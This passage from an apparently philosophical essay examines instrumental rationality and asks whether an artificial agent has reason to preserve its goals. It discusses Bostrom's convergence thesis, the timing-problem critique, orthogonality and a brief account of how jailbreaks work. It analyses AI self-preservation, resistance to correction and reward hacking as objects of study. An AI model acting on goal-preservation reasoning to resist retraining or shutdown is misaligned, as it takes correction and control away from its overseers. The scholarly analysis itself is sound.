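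Suppose Ana drops the marathon for no reason. On Reath's account, withdrawing the commitment ends the requirement that came with it, and he doesn't say that she needs a reason to withdraw it. But she has skipped the assessment that made the marathon an end she set through reason. For Bratman, it would matter whether she does this often. Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing would support the harshest verdict, that Ana isn't really acting, but the case of the mother who can't sign the adoption papers makes that argument hard to accept. Without that argument, the constitutive norms give us grounds to criticize Ana if she habitually drops ends for no reason, but not much if she does it once.

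Finally, suppose Ana slips on the ice, hits her head, and wakes up with no interest in running. She has lost her end, but she has violated no norm of agency, because losing it was not an exercise of her will. The same would be true if someone had drugged her, though he would have wronged her. She might still have had a reason to guard against the loss beforehand. Schmidtz observes that Ulysses would shrug if he expected the Sirens to take away his desire for broccoli, but he has himself tied to the mast because he wants to survive regardless of how he later feels about survival. The question of goal preservation is whether rational agents generally have reason to protect their ends like this.

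People lose many ends more gradually. Reath remarks that people often come to have an end without deciding on it, and they can lose one in the same way. If Ana skips a run in February, then a week of runs, and notices in April that she stopped thinking about the marathon some time ago, there may be no moment at which she gave it up. She may have been incoherent for some weeks in between, but by April she no longer is.

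## Whether instrumental reason tells an artificial agent to keep its goals

Ulysses protected one of his ends because he knew what would threaten it. Some writers on artificial intelligence think that a sufficiently intelligent machine would protect almost any final goal it had ("goal" is their usual word for what philosophers call an "end"). If they are right, a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist correction. But Ana can satisfy the instrumental principle by dropping the marathon, so it would be surprising if the same principle forbade a machine to drop its goal.

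### Bostrom's argument

An agent's future actions are more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has those goals. Bostrom (2012) infers from this in *The Superintelligent Will* that the agent has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He limits the argument to final goals because a sensible agent changes its subgoals whenever it learns something useful. For example, a paperclip-making machine that finds a cheaper kind of wire will change its plans but keep its final goal of making paperclips.

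Bostrom counts goal preservation among the "convergent" instrumental values, along with survival, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Each would help an agent succeed across a wide range of goals and situations, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He is therefore predicting what a skilled planner would do, and the prediction doesn't depend on whether the planner would be at fault for doing otherwise. Stephen Omohundro, who made a similar argument in 2008, called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because people usually have good instrumental reasons to fill in their tax returns but no drive to do so.

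Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping a goal may matter more than surviving. Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips, and it can copy itself exactly. By the standard of that goal, little is lost if someone switches the machine off and the copy goes on making paperclips, but much more is lost if the machine survives and turns to something else.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a case in which something prompts a paperclip maximiser to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The machine should ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be its current goal. The beauty of a rainforest is irrelevant unless it affects paperclip production. The paper also gives an exception, in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it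 to change its goal. If obeying would leave thirty paperclips in existence and refusing would leave none, it should obey.

Bostrom lists four exceptions to the claim that an agent has instrumental reason to keep its final goals. An agent may change its goals to win other agents' trust, for example by coming to value keeping its commitments for their own sake and letting others verify this. It may change them to please or frustrate others who care what its goals are. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or part of its goals may take more resources to store than that part is ever likely to be worth. In each case, the agent judges the change by the goals it has beforehand.

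People often seem happy to let their final goals drift. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake, though she may not like children now. He suggests that she may already value becoming a person who cares about someone else in this way. That may be true of some parents, but perhaps people often don't see their current final goals as something to defend.

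### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends on the basis of reasons. Their argument concerns means-rationality and goes roughly like this:

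1. An agent breaches means-rationality only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
2. Before it abandons a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve that goal.
3. After it abandons the goal, the goal is no longer its own, so it doesn't need to take the means.
4. So at no time does abandoning the goal breach means-rationality.

If Ana gives up the marathon in February, she does nothing incoherent by staying at home on race day. We should expect this on the wide-scope reading.

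Ends-rationality might give an agent a reason to keep a good goal. But it might also give it a reason to abandon its goal, and Bostrom wants his conclusion to hold for agents with almost any goal, including silly ones. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly assumes that a highly intelligent machine will use its intelligence to achieve its goals, and will not conclude that they are pointless. Someone who defends goal preservation on this assumption can't also rely on the machine's ability to see that its goal is worth having.

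In online discussion of the paper, Southan also set aside two other reasons for keeping a goal. A pacifist may refuse a pill that would make him willing to kill because he thinks killing is wrong, but the convergence thesis does not assume that moral truths exist. Losing a goal may also make a person worse off, but it cannot make a machine worse off if the machine has no well-being.

Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it for that reason can be instrumentally rational. Southan claims only that an agent would not be instrumentally *irrational* if it abandoned its goal, since a means can be useful without being required. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow makes the related point that although being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time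 it would take more than the money.

### Pressing the button

Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips expects to make 100 of them if it keeps that goal. It can press a button that would replace this goal with the goal of making staples. If it presses the button, ten paperclips already on the production line will still come out, and it will then make 500 staples.

An expected-utility maximiser scores each possible result with a utility function, a numerical measure of how well the result satisfies its goals. It weights these scores by their probabilities and chooses the option with the highest total. If a paperclip counts for one and a staple for nothing, pressing the button scores 10 and leaving it alone scores 100, so the machine will not press it. The machine makes this choice with its current utility function, which gives no weight to the staples it would value after the change.

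We can use the same method to work out how much the machine should give up to protect its goal. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that someone else will press the button. If the machine does nothing, it can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82 paperclips. A cover for the button that uses the wire for five paperclips would leave it with 95, so the cover is worth building. A cover that uses the wire for twenty would leave it with only 80. The machine should give up at most 18 paperclips for complete protection.

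A machine might instead simply lose its goal, aiming to make paperclips at one moment and not at the next. The argument of Southan and colleagues works well for this case, because the machine never both has the goal and neglects a means to it. Ana's loss of interest after her fall on the ice is like this. Dropping the marathon on a whim may be similar, since deciding not to run and ceasing to intend to run are the same event.

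Pressing the button *causes* the machine to lose its goal, so it still has the goal while it is pressing. At that moment it wants to make 100 paperclips and believes that it must leave the button alone to make them. It is as incoherent as Ana was in November, even if only for a fraction of a second. It could have avoided this by giving up the goal first, but then it would not have needed the button.

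### What the critics and the authors say

This complaint already appears in the paper as the delay objection. In the online discussion, one critic makes it with a simplified version of the paper's example. Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. According to the timing argument, she is not irrational on the first day, when she paints, or on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic says that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because keeping the goal is a necessary means to achieving it.

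Southan and colleagues reply that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will lack the means to your goal, but not when the means you will lack is the goal itself. If Marian throws away her paint, she will still want a blue wall tomorrow and will be unable to finish it. If she gives up the goal instead, she will never be failing to achieve a goal she still has.

The critic answers that means-irrationality consists in neglecting the means, not in failing to achieve the goal. This seems right. Suppose a man wants his daughter to inherit his house and knows that he must sign a will, but never signs one. His goal goes unmet only after his death, when he no longer has any goals, but he was irrational while alive. Conversely, someone who takes every necessary means and fails through bad luck is not irrational. So the fact that Marian won't have the goal on the second day doesn't excuse what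 she does on the first.

*Instrumental Rationality and Proceeding Acceptably Over Time* discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's suggestion that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, no single missed run would cost Ana the marathon, but missing all of them would. If Tenenbaum is right, "at no time irrational" doesn't imply "not irrational". But this helps the critics less than it seems to, because Ana has her end throughout the winter, whereas Marian loses hers halfway through.

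Tenenbaum's theory also ties instrumental requirements to intentional actions rather than intentions. Brunero objects in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence* that a person can be instrumentally irrational about something she intends to do but hasn't begun. If he is right, it makes no difference whether our machine presses the button before or after it starts on the first paperclip.

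Other critics suspected that the argument works only for short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions would each produce ten paperclips immediately, but one would also turn the machine into a cake maker. A machine that counts only the next ten paperclips will be indifferent between them, but one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make will prefer to keep making paperclips. Southan answered that the argument doesn't depend on how far ahead an agent looks, and that it isn't a prediction of what any agent will do.

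That answer leaves much of Bostrom's position intact, because he is predicting how agents will behave. If skilled planners usually keep their goals because doing so is useful, their designers have a problem whether or not abandoning a goal would be irrational. Southan and colleagues can reply that if rationality permits both keeping and abandoning a goal, we can't predict which a machine will do just from knowing that it is rational. This is a good reply to anyone who tries to derive the prediction from means-rationality alone, but it doesn't apply to an expected-utility maximiser, which will not press the button in our example.

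Another critic thought that the paper had separated goals from desires, and that what remained was hardly a goal. Someone who tells their boss that their goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, is closer to lying than to having a goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. If such an intention commits the agent to being the cause of the end, as Korsgaard thinks, it is hard to reconcile with knowingly pressing a button that will prevent that end. But nothing in Korsgaard's account requires an agent to keep willing the end.

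### Which agents keep their utility function

Part of the disagreement concerns which goal an agent uses to evaluate the future. Let *u*₀ be the machine's utility function now, *u*ₜ the one it will have at a later time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world at that time. One critic contrasted an agent that maximises the expected value of

Σ *u*₀(*s*ₜ)

with an agent that maximises the expected value of

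Σ *u*ₜ(*s*ₜ).

The first agent judges every future state by its present standard, including states in which it will no longer accept that standard. The second judges each state by whatever standard it will have at the time. If our machine is of the second kind, and a staple counts for as much as a paperclip once the machine has the new goal, pressing the button scores 10 + 500 = 510, so the machine should press it.

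The critic expects people to build machines of the first kind, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful machines of any other kind. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it is a different argument. It relies on what designers are likely to build, whereas the convergence thesis was supposed to cover any likely superintelligence, however alien.

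Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter had already studied the question formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They consider agents that can rewrite their own utility functions and distinguish three ways such an agent might evaluate its options.

A hedonistic agent scores future events with the utility function it will have when they happen. It does best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the maximum score. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but overlooks how a modification would change its later behaviour. In our example, it would expect to make 100 paperclips whether or not it pressed the button, so it would be indifferent and might press it by accident. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the change in its behaviour and so expects only 10 paperclips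 if it presses the button.

Everitt and his colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will modify itself only in ways that leave its later behaviour equally good by its original utility function. For example, it could start counting each paperclip as two points instead of one, because that wouldn't change what it does. The proof assumes that a modification matters only through its effect on the agent's later behaviour, so it doesn't cover cases like Bostrom's, in which other agents respond to the change of goal itself or the agent cares what its goals are.

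One participant in the online discussion suggested that the timing argument was either basically the result about hedonistic agents or dependent on an agent that doesn't evaluate the future at all. Southan denied both, saying that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything and that the point is only that it doesn't *dissatisfy* anything. But when a realistic agent decides whether to press the button, it counts pressing as a loss of 90 paperclips. The theorem therefore supports Bostrom's argument as applied to realistic agents. It also shows that "a rational agent maximises utility" is not enough to establish his conclusion, because the hedonistic agent maximises utility too.

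### How often random desires favour keeping them

Everitt and his colleagues ask what an agent will do given the way it evaluates its options. Gallow asks what we should expect if we know almost nothing about what the agent wants. He calls his agent Sia and represents her desires by a function *D*, which assigns to each possible way for the world to be, *W*, a number *D*(*W*) for how well it would satisfy her. He treats Sia's desires as a random sample from all such functions, on three assumptions:

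- The expected value of *D*(*W*) is the same number, μ, for every world.
- *D*(*W*) is as likely to exceed μ by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Learning how much Sia desires some worlds tells us nothing about how much she desires the others.

Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is just as likely to prefer one act to another as the other way round. We can't infer much about goal preservation from this, because keeping a goal is useful mainly when there are later choices to make. So he also considers a two-stage decision. Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or she can change her desires, in which case she will choose *a*.

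Suppose first that Sia cares only about which prize she gets. There is a probability of one half that she prefers *a*. If she does, she will get it whether or not she changes her desires, so she is indifferent. If she prefers *b*, she will keep her desires. She has no reason to change them in either case.

Now suppose that she may also care whether her desires change. She compares one world, in which she changes her desires and gets *a*, with the better of two worlds in which she keeps them. She is more likely to prefer the better of two worlds than the single alternative, so Gallow concludes that her probability of keeping her desires is more than 50 per cent. If her desires for the three worlds also have the same probability distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best, and the probability is two-thirds. With nine prizes instead of two, it would be nine-tenths.

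In the remaining third of cases, Sia prefers getting *a* with changed desires to getting *a* with her old ones. She must therefore care about the change for its own sake, so she falls under Bostrom's exception for agents with goals about their own goals. A machine that cares only about paperclips has no such preference, so under Gallow's model it has even less reason to change in this decision than a randomly chosen Sia.

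Other decisions have different results. Suppose Sia's only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing it will switch her goal to pushing the right button, and pushing the right one will switch it back. If she pushes neither, she keeps her goal but never does anything to achieve it. Gallow expects the bias towards keeping desires to appear in many other decisions, but he has no probability distribution over the decisions Sia might face, so he can't say how common it is overall.

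Gallow finds two other biases. If the values of *D*(*W*) follow a common normal distribution, Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. Other things being equal, she also tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. The second bias can favour risking death. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. More of the possible plans begin with Russian roulette, so a Sia who chooses a whole plan at the start is likely to play. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, or better reasoning and technology.

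A bias towards keeping her desires does not make Sia likely to do whatever would protect them. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they are still unlikely to choose either. Sia might resist people who try to shut her down and change her desires, but those people might also be useful to her in other ways. Gallow thinks we would need to know much more about the decision she faces to predict what she would do. He also grants Bostrom, for the sake of argument, that she has desires and that we should treat them as random, although training a machine for a task might make some desires much more likely than others.

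### Coherence or maximisation

If instrumental rationality is a matter of coherence, an agent may not press the button while it has a goal that it believes pressing will prevent it from achieving. But coherence doesn't require the agent to build a cover for the button. With a one-in-five chance that somebody else will press it, the agent will probably make its 100 paperclips anyway, so the cover is useful but not necessary. Bostrom's argument is mainly about precautions like the cover, so it needs a principle that gives agents reason to take useful means as well as necessary ones.

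Unlike Korsgaard's maximiser, a machine with a single goal never has to sacrifice one end for another, but maximising still requires more of it than taking the necessary means. Ana, after running a marathon, will not spend the summer remeasuring the course to make sure that she ran the full distance. Bostrom considers a machine that might do something similar. Its goal is to make 32 paperclips, and after making them it could go on acquiring resources to check that there really are 32, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. An expected-utility maximiser will keep checking if doing so doesn't lower its expected utility in some other way.

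Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The obvious account is that something promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but that requires a baseline for comparison. If another factory would make the same paperclips anyway, keeping the goal may not raise the expected number. In the button example, the comparison is clear only because we specified what would happen if the machine pressed the button.

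The two readings also differ over what giving up a goal involves. For a maximiser that judges by its present utility function, dropping the goal is either an option it scores by that function, like pressing the button, or an event that may happen to it, which it has reason to prevent. Ana, by contrast, can reconsider whether to run without asking whether doing so would make her more likely to finish the race. If a machine could reconsider its goals in this way, we could not tell from Bostrom's argument whether it would keep them.

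## Whether the constraints apply to artificial agents

Bostrom's paperclip machine plans superbly in the service of a goal that hardly anyone would think worth having. If Kantians are right about agency, something is wrong with that combination, and a clever enough machine might notice and give up paperclips for something better. People do argue this way. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, finds it surprisingly common to hear that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. He cites András Kornai, whose work on machine morality starts from Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

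1. Some artificial systems are agents in the sense that the norms of agency require.
2. Constitutive norms bind anything that is an agent in this sense.
3. Those norms limit which final goals an agent may hold.
4. A highly capable agent would do what the norms that bind it require.
5. So the final goals of a highly capable artificial agent are not arbitrary.

The second premise only states what constitutivists mean by a constitutive norm. The third is much less secure, because the arguments against Street's coherent Caligula all had gaps. Even if someone closed those gaps, the conclusion would not follow. It is a prediction about what machines will be like, whereas a norm concerns what an agent must do, and people often fail to do what they must.

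### Skill at means

The main opposing view is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The name comes from a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents an agent. Bostrom thinks that nearly all of these agents are logically possible. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon make itself less intelligent.

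Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at planning and finding means. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner who, for example, books all his dental work for Tuesdays.

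The thesis is compatible with there being moral facts that would move any fully rational being, because a machine could be superb at finding means and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Bostrom close to Hume, and at odds with Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that the capacity for instrumental reasoning might lead to moral insight. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate. Even if some beliefs can, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent machine might never acquire them.

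Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He prefers the term "efficiency" to "intelligence", since all that matters is whether an agent achieves its goals in a wide range of situations. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that describing them would take five planets' worth of material. He claims that a highly intelligent agent *can exist* with more or less any other goal. He doesn't claim that an agent could move freely from one goal to another, or that anyone is likely to build such an agent.

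Armstrong's main argument is that anyone who denies that an intelligent agent could have the goal of making paperclips must accept some very strong claims. They must believe that a human society with vast resources and a million years to work on it would fail to design such an agent, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one. They must also believe that a rich and highly motivated society could not pursue the goal itself.

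A Kantian could question the last one. Suppose a society covers the earth with paperclips because a powerful being has threatened to destroy it otherwise. The society's final end is surely survival, and the paperclips are a means. Armstrong's working definition doesn't distinguish final ends from means. He counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so something that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. This test is sensible for predicting what a machine will do, but meeting it is very different from willing an end in the Kantian sense.

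The orthogonality thesis doesn't contradict the claim that agency limits which goals one *may* hold. Armstrong points out that there have been saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed public executions, and he thinks we could build a machine with any goal that even one person has had. Korsgaard accepts that serial killers exist, but thinks they violate a norm that binds them. The two claims conflict only if an agent can't have a forbidden goal, or would give it up once it was capable enough.

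### Müller and Cannon's two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligent machines relies on an ambiguity. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. Together they are supposed to show that AI threatens humanity's survival.

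Müller and Cannon are willing to accept both premises, the claim about losing control and the orthogonality thesis, on a charitable reading. But they think the first is plausible only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, like ours but greater, and the second only if it means skill at achieving given goals. The argument is invalid if the word changes meaning between the premises, and they think that keeping one meaning throughout makes one of the premises false.

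General intelligence, on their view, includes the ability to reflect on goals. An adult playing chess with a young child may let the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game, and may abandon the game if something more important comes up. Their other comparison is between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that escaped human control would have to be more like the general. If a chess computer can work out that it would win more games by taking over the electricity supply, it is no longer reasoning only about the board, and they ask why it would not also consider whether winning matters.

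Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. It is supposed to be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that stabbing its opponent would hurt her or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

The line is less arbitrary than it looks, because the thoughts in the first group all concern what would help the machine win. The orthogonality thesis allows the machine to have the other thoughts too. It requires only that they could affect the machine's choices solely through their bearing on winning. To bribe its opponent, the machine would have to understand that people like money, dislike being stabbed, and think that some things matter more than Go. Knowing that winning by bribery is dishonourable would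 help it predict how spectators are likely to react. Someone who fears superintelligence can then use the same notion of intelligence throughout the argument, namely skill at finding means across a very wide range of situations.

Müller and Cannon doubt that a system could have such wide skill without being able to reflect on its goals. They connect this to the frame problem, the problem of how a system determines what is relevant in a given situation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that, because of the frame problem, neither orthogonality nor the convergence of instrumental values applies to real-world intelligence. The problem is real, since nobody could list in advance everything that might affect the outcome of a war. But history has had plenty of generals who were excellent at judging what was relevant to winning and never asked whether the war was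 just.

Müller and Cannon also consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to find out by reflecting. They reply that anyone who warns that AI puts humanity at "risk" would then be speaking only from their own ethical standpoint. The second is to suppose that a machine might understand what it ought to do without being motivated to do it. They think this needs a lot of argument.

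### Being able to change a goal and wanting to

In *Existentialist Risk*, an episode of his podcast, Blackman introduces a bolder claim by the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen. They argue that we can't align the moral values of an artificial general intelligence with our own, because creating one also gives it the intellectual capacity it needs to be free, and so to reject the values its makers gave it.

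If they are right, designers can't guarantee that a generally intelligent machine will keep the goals they chose. But it would be as free to reject good values as bad ones. Like Korsgaard's heroic existentialist, it could survey everything it might care about and commit itself to paperclips. So their argument doesn't support the conclusion that its goals would be non-arbitrary. Calling alignment impossible on these grounds also seems too strong. A child raised to be honest is free to reject honesty later, but most parents still think it worth trying to raise her that way, because being free to reject honesty doesn't make her likely to do so.

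Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, makes a similar distinction in defence of orthogonality. He grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers, and that it could probably reconsider its goals. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will rarely have a motive to change that goal, for the same reasons that agents tend to preserve their goals. Müller and Cannon have therefore shown at most that the machine is *able* to revise its goals.

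But people do revise their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. He first suggests that we might count only basic biological drives as final goals in humans, such as the drive to breathe, which nobody revises. This seems a poor reply because it would imply that Ana's marathon was never a final end, though she runs it for its own sake, and would leave us without a word for the ends that people spend most of their lives on. His better suggestion is that the processes that give a machine its goals may be independent of its reasoning in a way that ours are not, so orthogonality could hold for machines even if it is false of humans.

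Dung also answers an argument from metaethics that Olle Häggström has discussed. Suppose there are objective moral truths, and a superintelligence would know them. Suppose also that a strong form of moral internalism is true, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Many philosophers hold such views. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

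Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and doesn't predict what such judgements will cause. Internalists don't deny that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent advice and be completely unmoved by it. They say that she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to do anything, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. So if a machine announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, internalism implies only that it wasn't making a genuine moral judgement, which Dung observes is not comforting.

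A constitutivist about agency can be in the same position. If a commitment to the moral law is part of being an agent, then a machine without that commitment is a shmagent rather than an agent, but it can still control a factory, and the people in its way are no safer. Bostrom also allows for this, since he accepts that a very powerful system might contain nothing that clearly resembles beliefs and desires.

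### Bound but not moved

Suppose instead that the machine is an agent and that the norms do bind it. They might still make no difference to what it does. The instrumental principle bound Ana even on the winter mornings when she stayed in bed. Constitutivists argue that an agent can violate a constitutive norm, because otherwise it would not be a norm, so they can't infer that a machine will comply with a norm just because the norm binds it.

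So the argument needs the premise that highly capable agents do what such norms require. This is fairly safe for the instrumental principle, since being capable in Bostrom's sense largely consists in taking good means to one's ends. But skill at taking means doesn't include skill at choosing ends. If we defined a capable agent as one that also responds to every norm that binds it, the premise would be true by definition, but we would have no reason to expect that merely making machines better at solving problems would make them capable in that sense. The hopeful argument is therefore open to the same objection that Müller and Cannon raise against the fearful one, because it needs a demanding notion of capability to show that the machine will behave well, but a modest one to apply to the machines people are likely to build.

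Peter Railton's hypothesis, which Dung discusses, supports the premise without relying on a definition. Railton suggests that learning to respond to the ethically relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, and he cites evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, a machine that became highly intelligent through learning would tend to become morally responsive in the process, and its designers could not easily remove that responsiveness without damaging its other abilities. He doesn't say that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

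Dung answers that this concerns a machine's moral abilities and not its goals. But the two aren't fully separate if responding to someone's pain includes giving it some weight in deciding what to do. Still, the way engineers train most advanced systems gives Dung's view some support. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much as possible of a reward that its designers specify. The designers can choose almost any reward, as long as it isn't too rare to learn from, and train the system to become excellent at getting it. Video-game programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely, without playing the game as its designers intended. If the reward determines the goal, these programs are skilled at pursuing a pointless goal.

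That last step is open to question. A system rewarded for points might come to pursue something that only happened to accompany points during training, though nothing guarantees that this goal would be better. Dung leaves it open whether designers could use an equally wide range of rewards to train a system for the complex real-world tasks that a superintelligence could perform. Railton's hypothesis suggests that they could not. The game-playing programs don't refute him, because going round in circles for points takes little understanding.

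### Sarma's argument about optimisers

All this assumes that a machine could be an agent. *Agency and Architectural Limits*, a paper of February 2026 by Radha Sarma, argues that the most familiar kind of AI system can't be one. Its target is language models that developers train with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings as a single score, and further training adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly. The argument can be set out like this:

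1. Norms can govern an agent, but they can't govern an instrument.
2. For norms to govern a system, it must treat some boundaries as absolute and not as costs to weigh against benefits.
3. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross such a boundary, even if going on would score higher.
4. Whatever stops it must work as a direct interruption and not as a further piece of reasoning.
5. A language model trained on human feedback settles everything it does by maximising a single score.
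6. A system that does this treats every boundary as a cost, and has nothing outside the maximising that could stop it.
7. So norms can't govern such a model, and it is an instrument.

Sarma distinguishes rules, which forbid particular outputs, from norms such as "do not assert things without enough evidence", which cover situations nobody has foreseen. The paper compares an autopilot with a human pilot whose instruments give contradictory readings in a storm. The autopilot goes on calculating, while the pilot stops relying on the instruments because continuing would be impermissible, not because a calculation favored stopping.

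The demand for a direct interruption comes from a regress. An exhausted doctor who tries to work out whether she is too exhausted to think clearly has to rely on the capacity she is checking, so she would need a second check on the first, and then a third. Sarma concludes that something outside the reasoning has to interrupt it, as pain does when it makes us pull a hand from a hot stove.

A single score seems incompatible with constraints of this kind. In Sarma's example, factual accuracy contributes 100 points and a user's satisfaction contributes 10. A system that adds up points will sacrifice accuracy if doing so adds 101 points of satisfaction. Training it to refuse certain requests only increases the number of points needed to make it comply. On this view, a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, works by changing the situation until compliance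 scores higher than refusal.

The weakest premise is that the model settles everything by maximising a score. Sarma considers the objection that human beings are products of optimisation too, since natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. The reply is that selection shaped our brains but doesn't run them. It left us with mechanisms that follow their own logic, including some that let us override a craving. This is a good reply, but much the same seems true of a trained network. Training favoured certain internal settings because they led to high scores. The model uses those settings when it later writes an answer, and it need not calculate what the answer would score. So the scoring doesn't rule out a mechanism in the model that works as an absolute boundary. Training might have produced one because it worked, just as evolution did.

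Sarma anticipates part of this and argues that even if a model represents a norm internally, the representation still becomes a number when the model generates text. But the pilot's conviction that she must stop also has to become nerve signals to her hands. A system can produce a single output without having traded everything off on one scale to reach it. This doesn't show that current models have absolute boundaries, but it does mean we would have to examine them to find out, which Sarma's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

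A smaller difficulty is Sarma's claim that ranking values in strict order still involves trading them off, because the system must at some point stop pursuing the first value and turn to the second. That isn't so if the second value only breaks ties. Someone who always gives the most accurate answer, and considers politeness only when two answers are equally accurate, never trades accuracy for politeness. Another difficulty is that the account of interruption is hard to combine with the account of norms. If norms cover situations nobody has foreseen, recognising a violation, such as a weak inference in an unfamiliar legal case, will often take a lot of reasoning.

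Even if Sarma were right about moral norms and norms of evidence, the instrumental principle might still apply to an optimiser. Ana is subject to that principle because she has committed herself to an end, not because an alarm goes off, which she ignores. Even if she weighed all her values on a single scale, she would be incoherent if she kept the marathon as her end and neglected the training.

### Whose ends are they?

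Kantians usually deny that machines are agents for a different reason, namely that machines don't set their own ends. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that present systems follow hypothetical imperatives that programmers have written into them for the sake of the users' happiness. Such a machine cannot choose to do otherwise. At best it resembles Kant's shopkeeper, who acts in agreement with duty but not *from* duty when he charges everyone the same price because it is good for business. Manna and Nath add that for Kant a moral agent must have a freedom outside the ordinary chain of causes, which they don't think any deterministic system could have.

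Thomas Powers thought that machines might make better Kantians than we do, because we suffer from weakness of will, while a machine's output follows automatically once it has concluded what it ought to do. For Kant, this would be a reason to doubt that "ought" applies to the machine, since he held that there are no imperatives for a holy will, which does what is right by necessity. The same doubt arises about the instrumental principle. If a machine could never fail to take the means to its ends, then on Korsgaard's view of error the principle would not bind it. On Lavin's weaker view, the principle would bind the machine as long as something would count as a violation.

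Franz, in *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous*, asks whether machines deserve even to be called "heteronomous", a word he applies to beings who determine their ends by hypothetical imperatives. Saying that a machine follows hypothetical imperatives suggests that it has ends. But Kantians have long debated whether following a hypothetical imperative is itself a free choice, and machines don't seem to make such choices. Franz suggests that a machine is a tool of beings who set ends. When a satnav finds the quickest way to the airport, the imperative "if you want to catch your flight, take the ring road" applies to the driver, since only the driver has a flight to catch.

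*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, instead treats agency as a cluster of seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, assigning expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing these things more or less independently. A system can have each capacity to a greater or lesser degree. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef is a modest sort of agent, and so is a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.

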